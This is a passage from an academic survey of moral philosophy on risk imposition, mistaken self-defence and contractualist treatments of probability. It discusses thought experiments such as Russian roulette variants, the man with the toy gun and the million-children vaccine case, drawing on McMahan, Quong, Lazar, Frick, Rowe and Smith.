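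McMahan does not say how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable. He asks whether the agent was engaged in a type of activity known to risk significant harm, or ought to have noticed a particular danger. Driving, unlike making a phone call, is such an activity. This test brings back the reference class problem, because a drive in a well-kept car also belongs to a safer class than drives in general. McMahan himself notes that someone who merely goes out in public can infect a frail person with a fatal flu.

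He also considers a car that veers towards another driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers have imposed the same risk on each other, but he thinks only the one whose car is out of control is liable. He concludes that imposing a risk doesn't make someone liable unless she also causes a threat.

That has an awkward consequence for Live Round. Suppose the cylinder has stopped on an empty chamber, and a bystander who doesn't know this can stop the shooter only by killing her. The shooter threatens nobody, so she isn't liable. Bowen points out that people who aren't liable keep their right against harm and may usually defend their rights. The shooter could then permissibly fight off the bystander who is trying to save her housemate. McMahan is drawn to the opposite verdict when he discusses a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that he wrongly believes to be loaded. He suspects that the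 attempt might be enough for liability, but he can't find a principled way to rule out that a murderous plan, or an attempt made last year, might be enough too.

### The man with the toy gun

The police have warned a shopkeeper about an armed robber. When she sees a man outside raise what looks like a pistol, she reaches for her own gun. The pistol is a convincing toy, and the man is on his way home from a fancy-dress party. On her evidence, the probability that he is about to shoot is 99 per cent, while on his it is 0.

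If rights and permissions both follow the facts, the man still has his right to life, and the shopkeeper violates it if she shoots, though with an excellent excuse. He may defend himself, and a bystander who knows about the toy may help him. McMahan takes this view of a frightened householder who lunges with a knife at the harmless twin of an escaped murderer. The householder may have had no time to discover her mistake, but unlike the stranger with the phone, she knows she is threatening somebody, so she has a responsibility to make sure the threat isn't unjust.

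If rights and permissions both follow the agent's evidence, the shopkeeper may shoot. On Zimmerman's correlativity thesis, the man then has no right that she hold her fire, because she has no duty to. He loses that right because of someone else's reasonable mistake. Otsuka describes a case in which the victim isn't even carrying a toy. A third party projects a lifelike image of a pistol onto the victim's hand, and a dignitary who is used to threats on her life draws a real pistol to shoot him. Otsuka holds that she is morally responsible for what she does, but not blameworthy. On the evidence-relative view, the third party could deprive the victim of his right against the dignitary by projecting the image.

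The toy and the projected image may still differ morally. Many philosophers think that a man who bluffs with an unloaded gun has no complaint if his victim believes him and shoots. They tend to think that an apparent attacker who did nothing to create the false impression does have a complaint. According to *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, the usual explanation is that deliberately harming someone wrongs him unless he has made himself liable to the harm. The man with the toy falls between these cases, and the strength of his complaint may depend on whether he should have realised how he would look from the shop.

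### Quong's moral limb

Quong, in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), lets evidence settle what a person may do but doesn't let it cancel other people's rights. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, examines his account in detail. On this account, somebody is liable to defensive harm when two conditions hold:

1. Her evidence permits her act only on the assumption that another person lacks a moral right.
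2. The other person does have that right, and so faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to it.

The shopkeeper's evidence permits her to shoot only if the man outside has lost his right to life. He hasn't, so she is liable. He may defend himself, others may help him, and she may not fight back. Quong says that people who treat others as if they had lost their rights go out on a "moral limb", and that it is reasonable for them to bear the consequences if they are wrong. Lang (2022) notes in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account* that a person in this position can be liable even though she is blameless.

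By contrast, the conscientious driver is not liable under Quong's test, because the risk is so small that his evidence permits him to drive even if every pedestrian keeps all her rights. The pedestrian may still be permitted to defend herself. In an interview on Public Ethics Radio, Quong said that an unconscious person falling from a cliff can't violate your rights, any more than a boulder can. He instead justified self-defense in such cases by a permission to harm innocent people when this is necessary to save your own life. If the pedestrian has that permission against the driver, he presumably has it against her too.

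Christie defends a rival account against Quong's criticisms, on which only culpable people are liable. The table compares four positions.

| Position | Is the driver liable? | Is the shopkeeper liable? | May the man with the toy defend himself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | yes | yes | yes |
| Quong | no | yes | yes |
| Only culpable people are liable | no | no | only on some ground other than her liability |
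| Rights and permissions follow the agent's evidence | no | no | yes, on his own evidence |

Quong's account gives odd results when we vary the evidence. Christie discusses two versions of the householder case, and in both the same harmless twin faces the same knife attack. In the first, the householder's evidence indicates that a murderer is at the door, but she believes without justification that the man is drugged and isn't responsible for what he does. Quong says that she is liable. In the second, she has misleading evidence that the man is drugged, and Quong says that she isn't liable. Her evidence now permits her to attack even if the man has lost no rights, because people may defend themselves even against the innocent.

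In Christie's other main example, Albert hates Betty. A runaway trolley appears to be heading for five people, and Albert can divert it onto a track where Betty is trapped. He ignores the five and diverts the trolley in order to kill her. In fact, the five were never in danger. Albert's evidence permits him to divert the trolley because saving five lives can justify infringing one person's right, and this justification doesn't depend on assuming that Betty has lost that right. So Quong's account implies that Albert isn't liable, though he is trying to murder her.

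Other philosophers address mistaken defence less directly. Helen Frowe calls it a myth that defenders have full and accurate knowledge, and holds that their permission to use force depends on what they reasonably believe. That explains why the shopkeeper may shoot, but her reasonable belief can't by itself settle what the man outside may do to her. Victor Tadros rejects McMahan and Quong's shared view that liable people have forfeited a right, and explains liability through duties instead. Someone who creates a threat may owe it to the victim to avert it, even if doing so leaves him worse off, and others may enforce that duty. If the shopkeeper discovered her mistake after firing, she would clearly have to do what she could to save the man. But Tadros still needs to explain what she owes him while she reasonably believes that he is the robber.

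### When each may kill the other

Two plain-clothes officers from different police forces are hunting the same murderer. They meet in a dark warehouse with their guns drawn, and each has excellent evidence that the other is the killer. If permissions depend on the agent's evidence, each may shoot. If rights also depend on it, neither officer would violate the other's rights by shooting.

It isn't absurd that two people could each be permitted to kill the other. McMahan accepts this in a case where everyone knows the facts. A bomber pilot in a just war has orders to destroy a military facility, and the explosion will kill innocent civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The raid is important enough to justify their deaths. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun, and McMahan thinks they may shoot the pilot down, since people need not always submit to a justified wrong. He also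 thinks that the pilot hasn't lost his right to life by acting with justification, so the pilot may attack them first, and that outsiders must stay neutral.

But the pilot and the civilians all keep their rights, so whoever dies is wronged, whereas on the evidence-relative view an officer who dies in the warehouse is not wronged.

A fact-relative view gives both officers a right to life, but McMahan's definition of liability implies that one officer is liable and the other isn't, though nothing distinguishes them. Each is liable only if he threatens unjust harm, and that harm is unjust only if the other officer isn't liable. McMahan could say that the one who drew first is liable, but they may have drawn at the same moment. Quong's second condition is circular in the same way unless it refers to the rights the officers had before they met.

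### Lazar on riskier killings

*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) describes a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for an unimportant commercial purpose and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own. In one version, a check has found no sign of life, and the probability that anyone is inside is 0.01. In another, Allie hears a voice that could be a television, and the probability is 0.8. Lazar holds that she violates Bruce's right to life in both versions, because he was inside, but wrongs him more seriously in the second. Lazar considers this difference objective, since the facts about her act include how likely she thought it was to kill an innocent person.

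His first argument is about disrespect. Let B be the value Allie puts on the profit from the demolition, and V the value she puts on not killing an innocent person. If she goes ahead when the probability of killing someone is 0.8, she acts as if B ≥ 0.8V, so she treats avoiding the death as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the probability is 0.01, she acts as if B ≥ 0.01V, so she could value avoiding the death at up to 100 times the profit.

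The second argument is about security, which Lazar defines as avoiding wrongful harm without having to rely on luck. By going ahead at 0.8, Allie shows that she would do the same at any lower probability. Bruce's safety therefore depends much more on luck than if she had shown only that she would accept 0.01.

Lazar argues that the relevant probability is the agent's own credence, provided it is sincere and sane. He rules out objective chance because Bruce was inside both times, so we can suppose the chance of killing him was the same. He rules out both evidential probability and the reasonable person's estimate because a number that Allie never had in mind is no evidence of her attitude to Bruce or of what she would do in other situations.

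Suppose Allie hears a human cry in central London and honestly takes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small primate whose screams sound human. Lazar calls this very stupid but says that her low credence is still the one that counts. If she were deceiving herself, her real credence would count. If she thought explosions couldn't hurt people, she would be insane, and different principles would apply.

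Bruce might think it unfair that his complaint is weaker because his killer was foolish. Oberdiek's reasonable-person standard would avoid that result. Lazar allows that Allie may also do wrong by failing to know what her evidence supports, and that Bruce's own probabilities might matter to his security. But he thinks her honest mistake shows no more disrespect than her actual credence implies.

If the building is empty, Lazar says, Allie is blameworthy for going ahead with a credence of 0.8 but wrongs nobody, because nobody had any prospect of being inside. That suggests that the shooter who fires at a pile of pillows while her housemate is in another city doesn't wrong him, whatever her evidence. Suppose instead that Bruce is one of ten people who are equally likely to be the person in the building. Allie's credence that she will kill *him* is then only 0.08, but Lazar thinks she wrongs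 him as much as before. The size of the wrong depends on her credence that she will kill some innocent person, while the facts determine whom she wrongs.

In mistaken defence too, the facts determine whether the defender violates a right, and her evidence affects how gravely she does so. In a further version, a sniper is firing on a crowd, and Allie sees Bruce on the building with what looks like a rifle but is a camera with a long lens. If she kills him, she violates his right even if she is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper, but she wrongs him much more if she is only 20 per cent sure. On this view, the shopkeeper violates the rights of the man with the toy, but less gravely than she would on weaker evidence.

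Lazar uses numbers to illustrate how this could affect what a defender may do. Killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer is certain that he is innocent and −50 if she is certain that he is liable, changing linearly with her credence in between. If she thinks it 50 per cent likely that he is liable, killing him counts as −75 if he is innocent and 0 if he is liable, so the expected value is −37.5. Without Lazar's principle, it would be −50. A goal worth 40 could therefore justify the killing with the principle but not without it. Under the principle, the defender's credence affects both the probability that she does wrong and the size of the wrong.

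Derek Parfit denied that the number of bullets in a revolver affects how wrong it is to murder someone with it. Lazar replies by imagining a revolver with 1,000 chambers. He thinks a murderer who loads 999 of them wrongs the victim more than one who loads a single chamber and happens to kill. He suggests that if people don't feel this difference strongly, it is because the intention to murder is so serious that other factors are hard to notice.

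### One million children

Contractualists look for the policy whose most serious individual complaint is as small as possible, without adding up different people's complaints. An *ex ante* contractualist discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm before anyone acts. An *ex post* contractualist considers the complaints people will have in the outcome.

Johann Frick defended the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines two of his examples. A virus will kill one million children unless the authorities produce a vaccine, and they can produce only one of three:

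- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom the authorities can already name.

Vaccine 2 will leave about 1,000 children dead. The probability that it will save every child is 0.999 to the power of one million, or roughly one in 10⁴³⁴. On the *ex post* view, this is a decisive reason to choose Vaccine 1, because at least one child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint will be stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg.

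Frick disagrees, and starts with a single child. Rüger illustrates the argument by scoring a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to the child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each of them that we did what was best for her. With Vaccine 3, however, the 1,000 named children would each lose 8 compared with Vaccine 1, while the others would each gain only 2. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

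### A gene that settles who dies

Rüger then changes Vaccine 3. Doctors have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 carry a gene that makes the vaccine useless to them. Before anyone learns which children they are, the computer system breaks down and the names are lost for good.

Given the evidence, each child has a one-in-1,000 probability of dying, the same as under Vaccine 2. But the gene already determines who will die, so the objective risk is 1 for 1,000 children and 0 for the rest. The table shows whether the vaccine is preferable to Vaccine 1 under each version of contractualism.

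| | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3, names known | Vaccine 3, names lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's evidential risk | 1/1,000 | 1 or 0 | 1/1,000 |
| Each child's objective risk | 1/1,000, if failures are a matter of chance | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| *Ex ante*, evidential probability | yes | no | yes |
| *Ex ante*, objective probability | yes, if failures are a matter of chance | no | no |
| *Ex post* | no | no | no |

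Frick uses evidential probability and argues that physical indeterminacy makes no moral difference to policies like these. He thinks the authorities could justify giving the vaccine without using a very expensive test that could identify the doomed children, because there are limits to what they must spend to learn more about any one child. As with Oberdiek's duty to investigate, the relevant evidence includes what the agent could reasonably obtain.

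An inexpensive test would be a problem for him. If the authorities had to run it, they would learn the names and then have to choose Vaccine 1. Every child's prospects would fall from 9.99 to 8, so each child would have a reason to ask the authorities not to run the test.

Rüger objects that losing information about people's identities shouldn't make the vaccine permissible. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages, each in a glass box. You must choose whether the villain shoots at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and the person inside will die if he shoots at it. The other 25 will only crack, leaving the people inside with scars that reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her, because no one else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

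Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's principle therefore requires you to let one hostage die. Rüger can't see how making the glass opaque could matter that much. Frick's best reply is that all 26 hostages would ask you to let one die if they cared only about their own prospects.

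That reply works only if the hostages have the same evidence as you. If Zeta can feel that her glass is thin but can't tell you, her probability of dying is 1 on her evidence and 1/26 on yours. You would be telling her you had done what was best for her when she knew you hadn't. You could justify the decision on your own evidence, but you could no longer say that she would have made the same choice.

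### The complaint of whoever has the gene

Michael Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb* (2015), thinks that the eventual victim's complaint should keep its full weight. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* sets out three of his cases, all of which involve a comet that carries a deadly pathogen. Officials can destroy the pathogen in a way that costs Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. Or they can use a method that endangers 40 million Californians:

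- In Dust, they release a cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain gene.
- In Wheel, an indeterministic roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball on one Californian.
- In Guns, each Californian has a separate gun pointed at him, with a one-in-40-million chance of firing.

If we discount by evidential probability, each Californian has only a trivial complaint in all three cases, so the officials should spare Bob's leg and endanger California. Otsuka thinks this is the wrong choice in Dust and Wheel. One Californian is certain to die, and the officials' inability to name the victim doesn't make the death less serious than the loss of a leg.

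*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a position between Frick's and Otsuka's. In Dust, "the Californian with the gene" refers to the same person whatever happens next, and that person can object to a 100 per cent risk of death. In Wheel, nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million chance of death before the wheel spins, so the officials may endanger California. In Guns, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 per cent, and that at least two die, about 26 per cent. An *ex post* contractualist who gives full weight only to deaths that are certain to occur would treat Guns differently from Wheel. On that view, however, a tiny chance that the ball in Wheel misses everyone would change the verdict, which seems arbitrary.

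The objective view's verdicts depend on physics. If determinism is true and leaves only chances of 0 and 1, no wheel is indeterministic, and each child's fate under Vaccine 2 is as settled as if a gene determined it. The objective view would then forbid Vaccine 2 as well. Its defenders could appeal to deterministic chance, but they would have to explain why a child's genes count among the relevant facts and the exact state of her immune system doesn't. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at the physical level and thinks that relying on them makes a moral theory less attractive.

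Rahul Kumar also takes the *ex ante* side in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). He and other philosophers have pointed out that the *ex post* view seems to forbid useful activities such as aviation and bridge building, which are almost certain to kill somebody eventually. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that *ex ante* contractualism fits our intuitions about many public health cases however we interpret probability. This can't be true of every case, because in the case of the lost names the verdict on the vaccine changes with the interpretation.

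Sune Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the *ex post* view is still tenable. Holm distinguishes the wrongness of an action from the wrongness of deciding on it. On this view, giving Vaccine 2 is wrong because someone will die, and the authorities should decide against it because they know that this is practically certain. Holm also questions whether giving Vaccine 2 to a single child is as clearly right as Frick assumes, because some philosophers give extra weight to those who end up worst off.

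With Rüger's figures, that weight would have to be very large. Taking the square root of each value favours the worse off, but Vaccine 2 still scores higher, at 3.16 to Vaccine 1's 2.83. Frick can also reply that the authorities have only one decision to make. If they gave Vaccine 2 to one child and she died, Holm's distinction would let us call the action wrong and the decision right, but the authorities needed help with the decision.

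### Permission and complaint

Both debates make it hard to use a single kind of probability to decide both what an agent may do and who has a right or a complaint. The shopkeeper and the health authorities can act only on evidence they have or could reasonably get, so it makes sense to judge what they may do by that evidence. But if the same evidence also determines who has a right or a complaint, a projected image can remove a man's right to life, and a computer failure can reduce a doomed child's complaint to a thousandth of its size.

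Objective chances between 0 and 1 do little to fill the gap. The facts that matter to McMahan, Quong and Lazar are not matters of degree: whether the car will hit the pedestrian, whether the man is an attacker and whether Bruce is in the building. Only the objective version of contractualism needs intermediate chances, and its defenders have to specify which facts to leave out when calculating them.

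In Blank, the sleeper is in the bed, unlike the housemate in another city, but the gun can't hurt him because it holds a blank. Lazar says that Allie wrongs nobody if there are no relevant possibilities in which anyone was in the building. He doesn't say whether a live cartridge in place of the blank would be a relevant possibility for the sleeper.

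## 2021 to 2026: accounts of risk proposed after Rowe's objections

In 2021 Rowe used the example of a blank cartridge to argue that a risk cannot itself be a harm. He was replying to Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani, who all held that it can. He accepted their shared definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, which comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg.

### A blank cartridge on a park bench

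Rowe's example resembles Blank, except that the shooter, Beth, wants to kill her victim, Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and hasn't noticed her. Beth's credence that she will kill Adam is 1/6. If the gun had gone off, he would have been unharmed, though the smoke would have strengthened her belief that she had shot him. The risk existed only in Beth's mind, and Rowe thinks that a credence in one person's mind can't set back another person's interests. He calls this the Interference Objection.

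The objection applies first to Oberdiek, who held that imposing a risk harms people by leaving them with fewer safe options. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer use the path safely, even if he never goes that way. Rowe replies that a trap makes the path unsafe because of what it would do to anyone who stepped in it. Beth's gun does not make the bench unsafe in that way. If Adam saw the gun, he might run away in fear, but then the fear would harm him and the risk would no longer be pure.

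Rowe's objection still applies even though Oberdiek could reply that he measures risk by a reasonable person's estimate, not by Beth's own belief. The evidence for that estimate may lie outside anyone's mind, for example in the label on a box of cartridges, but a misleading label, like a mistaken belief, doesn't make the bench more dangerous.

Bowen criticises the same theory with cases in which the danger is real. A baby can't yet make autonomous choices, so nobody can harm it by taking such choices away, but playing Russian roulette on it would plainly matter. The sleeper in Live Round isn't choosing anything either. A bullet would have ended all his future choices, but since no bullet came, he wakes up with the same options as before.

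### Deadly Bingo

Rowe uses a different case, Deadly Bingo, against objective risk. Beth has a lottery machine with 20 numbered balls, connected to a gun that points at Adam and fires if the machine draws ball 13. Rowe asks when the risk could begin to harm Adam. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and none after a ball is drawn, because by then Adam has either been shot or escaped. So the risk could harm him only while the balls are tumbling.

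Suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, foresees that ball 13 will not come out. Rowe imagines a guardian who looks after Adam's interests and knows about the prediction. She would pay nothing to stop the machine, because Adam won't be shot. But if the risk were itself a harm, it would be rational for her to pay something to remove it.

To see how the test separates the risk from the injury, suppose that the machine draws one ball and that being shot would be a $600,000 loss to Adam. Without the prediction that ball 13 won't come out, the guardian should pay up to a twentieth of that, or $30,000, to stop the machine. If exposure to the risk were a further loss of $1,000, she should pay up to $31,000 without the prediction and up to $1,000 after hearing it. Rowe thinks she would pay nothing after hearing it, which means the exposure was never a loss of its own.

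A defender of Finkelstein could again reply that being safe is good in itself, so the guardian should still pay. When Rowe answers that Adam won't be shot, he assumes that nothing else about the machine is bad for Adam, which is the point in dispute.

Bowen argues for that assumption. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing. The snow did him no good, because he wanted it only in order to ski. Bowen thinks that we usually want to avoid risk only in order to avoid harm. If the harm never comes, frustrating that desire does us no harm. This also answers Finkelstein, who argued that a risk harms people by thwarting their preferences. Bowen allows that somebody might want to be free of risk for its own sake. But then Russian roulette would harm only people with that unusual desire, whereas subjecting someone to it matters morally whoever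 the victim is.

Perry argues that determinism reduces the chance to 0 or 1. Rowe instead assumes that ball 13 can have a 1/20 chance in a deterministic world, and denies that this chance is bad for Adam. But his predictor works from causes, so those causes must already fix which ball will come out. Stefánsson points out that Rowe's argument may make little sense if the process is indeterministic.

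### The best-informed reasoner

Stefánsson defends the view that a pure risk can be a harm. He borrows the philosopher Richard Bradley's definition of an objective probability as the credence of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible about the relevant facts. This reasoner doesn't have to exist, because the facts determine what she would believe.

Stefánsson describes a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences such stress or learns of the condition. Stefánsson thinks the risk may still set back her interest in safety. He compares the risk to temperature, since a hot day can make running unsafe for her whether or not she has looked at a thermometer.

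This answers the complaint that a risk exists only in the agent's mind. But Rowe also said that the tumbling balls in Deadly Bingo are just as separate from Adam's interests as Beth's credence is. The comparison with temperature doesn't clearly answer that objection, because heat affects a runner's body, whereas the machine does nothing to Adam unless ball 13 comes out.

Stefánsson answers Rowe's question about timing by saying that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that pressing it creates a probability above zero that the gun will fire. He concedes that if a perfect predictor can foresee that ball 13 won't come out, the probability was zero. The best judgement anyone could make would then be that Adam is safe. So Deadly Bingo doesn't show that an objective risk can be harmless, because on this definition Adam faced no objective risk.

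The definition has an advantage in the revolver cases because it makes risk depend on whether perfect prediction is possible, even if no predictor is present. If the onlooker in Predictor can foresee where the cylinder will stop, somebody could have foreseen it in Live Round too, so the sleeper faces the same risk in both cases and the onlooker's presence doesn't make him safer. But that risk is then zero, and the definition gives one in six only if nobody could have predicted the spin.

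Whether anybody could have predicted the outcome depends on which reasoners count as possible. If Laplace's all-knowing intelligence counts, then in a deterministic world every risk is 0 or 1, as Perry argued. We might instead count only reasoners who use instruments that somebody could actually build. Suppose that the best possible camera could measure the push on the cylinder to within 0.1 per cent, and that the push turns the cylinder ten times. A reasoner who knew the friction exactly could then predict where the cylinder would stop to within about seven degrees. Each chamber takes up 60 degrees, so she would know which chamber was coming in about three games out of four. In the other games she would have narrowed it down to two, so one in six would almost never be the right figure for the risk.

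We could instead count only the instruments that exist at the time. But then the invention of a better camera would make Russian roulette less dangerous to the people who sleep through it, even if nobody pointed the camera at a gun. If we count only what the shooter could have found out, the probability is no longer objective in the sense that Stefánsson wants. He intends his account to work whether or not determinism is true, but in a deterministic world it gives a risk between 0 and 1 only if something limits what the ideal reasoner can know. (He suggests in a note that best-system chances could also answer Rowe.)

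Stefánsson says that if perfect prediction is impossible, Rowe has given no reason to think that the guardian wouldn't pay to stop the machine. She would pay, but Rowe can agree, because for all the guardian knows Adam may be shot, and that possibility alone justifies paying up to $30,000. To show that the exposure is a separate harm, Stefánsson needs a reason for the guardian to pay more than that.

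### Wrong because killing is wrong

Rowe says that Beth wrongs Adam by aiming at him what she believes is a loaded revolver, whether or not there was any objective chance of a shot. He thinks the wrong is less serious than it would be if the risk were also a harm. Whether his Interference Objection also applies to wrongs depends on what it is to wrong someone. If rights protect people only against setbacks to their interests, a credence that sets back no interest can't violate a right. But if Beth wrongs Adam by treating him as someone to whom she owes no justification, her credence matters, because it is part of how she treated him. Rowe mentions both rights-based and justification-based accounts and doesn't choose between them.

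Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, proposes that it is wrong to risk killing someone because it is wrong to kill. This explains the wrong of pure risking without appealing to harm. Most theories instead appeal to something bad in the exposure itself, such as lost autonomy or the violation of a special right against risk.

Tom Parr and Adam Slavny had defended a similar idea in 2019. In their view, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. Russian roulette, for instance, makes it more probable that the shooter will violate the sleeper's right not to be killed. Maheshwari thinks this explanation fails for some of those facts. Part of what makes a murder wrong, for example, may be the murderer's intention. A shooter who pulls the trigger in order to kill already has that intention, so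 pulling the trigger doesn't make it more probable. Maheshwari also objects that to risk a bad result is to raise its probability, so the raised probability can't explain why risking it is wrong.

Thomson had seen a problem with any such explanation. If there is no bullet under the firing pin, the shooter harms nobody, so no act of harming can explain why she did wrong. Maheshwari answers that killing is still wrong in general, even though this shooter killed nobody. She compares risking with trying. Someone who tries to do something wrong and fails has still acted wrongly, because of what the attempt could have become.

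One of Maheshwari's cases closely resembles Blank. Bill plays Russian roulette on Joe, who is asleep, without knowing that the gun is fake. There is no objective risk, but Maheshwari can still say that Bill acts wrongly because killing Joe would be wrong.

Her account explains why wrongful risking is wrong, but it doesn't determine which kind of probability makes an act a case of risking. The shooter in Thought Empty risked killing her housemate if we go by the live round in the gun, but hardly did if we go by her evidence. The general wrongness of killing doesn't identify a victim either. It would explain equally well why someone acts wrongly when she fires at a pile of pillows she mistakes for her housemate, who is in another city.

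### What could easily have happened

Bowen agrees with Rowe that risk is not a harm. He thinks one could explain the wrong in Live Round by judging the shooter by the best available evidence, as Zimmerman and Quong would. He also sketches an explanation that doesn't depend on evidence or on a measure of probability. It starts from Timothy Williamson's image of one ball lying at the bottom of a hole and another balancing on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second ball was in danger because a breath of wind would have blown it off, while the first was safe.

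Philosophers call this modal safety, because it concerns what could have happened. They often call the complete ways things could have gone "worlds", and call a world "close" if it differs little from the actual one. Bowen suggests that we have rights against being harmed and also against being put in a position where we could easily have been harmed. Under his Safety Condition, one person has a right that another do something only if the other's failure to do it leaves the first person worse off in at least one close world, and the loss there is serious enough to create a duty.

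Live Round meets the condition even if determinism is true, as long as a slightly different push counts as a close possibility. Suppose again that the cylinder turns ten times and friction slows it at a constant rate. A push about 2.5 per cent harder or softer would have moved the stopping point by half a turn. So wherever the cylinder stopped, a change of that size or less would have brought the live round under the hammer. This is true in Predictor too, despite what the onlooker knows.

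In a deterministic world, however, a different push would have required a different past or a small exception to the laws of nature. Bowen's account therefore relies on treating such differences as minor, as we do whenever we say what would have happened if the shooter had pushed harder.

It is harder to decide which other worlds count as close. Suppose that in one version of Blank, the shooter took her cartridge from a box of 49 live rounds and one blank. In another, a factory had filled the whole box with blanks by mistake. She has the same evidence in both. In the first, she could easily have picked a live round, so the sleeper was unsafe. In the second, he seems to have been safe, unless the factory could easily have avoided the mistake. Lazar left open whether a live cartridge was a "relevant possibility" for the sleeper, and Bowen would have to settle much the same question about close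 worlds. In Thought Empty, the sleeper was clearly unsafe, so Bowen's condition allows him a right against the shot even though the shooter had good reason to believe that the gun was empty.

Closeness is also a poor guide to how serious a risk is. If the cylinder had 1,000 chambers and one live round, the round would still never be more than half a turn from the hammer, and as small a change in the push as with six chambers could have killed the sleeper. We could distinguish the two cases by saying that a smaller share of the close worlds contains a shot when there are 1,000 chambers, but that share looks like a probability.

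A driver who passes within a metre of a cyclist raises the same difficulty, because she could have hit him with a slight turn of the wheel. It doesn't follow that she violates his rights, since Bowen states only a necessary condition for having a right. Something else must then distinguish her from the shooter.

### Toast and 100,000 revolvers

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) also uses a gun that is very unlikely to fire as a central example. Smith compares it with a toaster. Each time a man makes toast, he runs a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. On McCarthy's theory, making toast infringes the neighbour's right against risk, but the reasons for making toast can outweigh the right. Smith thinks this makes rights too easy to outweigh, because wanting toast instead of bread isn't the kind of reason that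 could ever justify infringing one.

A right against high risks only, which McCarthy rejected, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that a risk counts as high if it is above one in 500,000. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random. Only one of them is loaded, with a single bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at somebody and pulls the trigger. The probability of a shot is 1/100,000 × 1/6, or one in 600,000, so on this view he infringes no right. With about 170 million revolvers, the probability would fall to one in a billion, close to that of the toast. Nobody may break a man's fingers to stop him from making toast, but Smith thinks that a bystander could use force to stop the revolver game, and a court could punish the player, however many revolvers there are.

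McCarthy attributed the difference to the player's intentions. Smith tests this by swapping the motives. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone promises him toast if he plays the game with the 100,000 revolvers. He only wants toast, but the game is hardly any better. Now suppose he uses a working toaster only to create a tiny risk to his neighbour. His attitude is nasty, but it would be excessive to use force against him.

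Smith explains the difference by how normal the harm would be. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, to the extent that it would need special explanation in terms of factors beyond the action. If a neighbour died because somebody made toast, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, how the fire took hold, and why nobody put it out. If someone died in a game of Russian roulette, even one with 100,000 revolvers, we wouldn't ask how such a thing could happen, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but none needs more explanation than another.

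To measure this, Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, starting from zero for the most normal. He compares the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act with the most normal worlds in which the act also causes the harm. The abnormality of the harm is the number of ranks between them. This number is large in the toast case but zero in Russian roulette, so the "normic" risk of Russian roulette is as high as it can be. Smith proposes that we have a right against high normic risks. He also accepts probability as a legitimate measure of risk, which explains why playing with more revolvers may still be less bad.

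Smith suggests that normalcy matters to rights because it bears on responsibility, though he calls this answer speculative. If a man making toast causes a fatal fire, he does so partly through a gas leak or faulty wiring that he didn't know about and couldn't control, so he isn't fully responsible for the death. But a man who kills someone at Russian roulette is fully responsible, however unlikely the death was.

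Smith applies the proposal to McCarthy's example of a man who can dump a chemical in a pond or a river. In Smith's version, the pond exposes one neighbour to a one-in-1,000 risk, and the river exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If those risks are independent, the probability that at least one person downstream will suffer is about 63 per cent. Suppose a high fence protects the river, but the probabilities are the same because some people will climb it. An injury to any particular person downstream would then need special explanation, whereas an injury to the neighbour would not. If we have rights only against high normic risks, the man infringes a right by using the pond but may infringe none by using the river. Smith accepts this, and says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse must appeal to something besides a right against risk.

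This account doesn't require chances between 0 and 1. Even if the exact push settles where the cylinder stops, a push that brings up the live round is no stranger than any other. The sleeper therefore faces a high normic risk in Live Round and in Predictor. In the other two revolver cases, the result depends on how we describe the act. In Blank, an injury would need a special explanation if we describe the shooter as firing a gun that holds a blank, but not if we describe her as firing a gun that holds what looks like a live round. In Thought Empty, a death would need no special explanation if we describe the shooter as firing a loaded gun, but if we describe the gun as one the shooter has just checked, we would want to know who put the round in. Smith admits in a note that different descriptions of an act may give different assessments of its risk, and that a complete theory would need a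 principled way to choose between them.

What needs explaining may also depend on who is asking. Suppose a landlord has installed dangerous wiring in every flat in a building. An electrician who knew this would find a toaster fire there quite normal, but a tenant who didn't would be astonished.

### Rules in place of numbers

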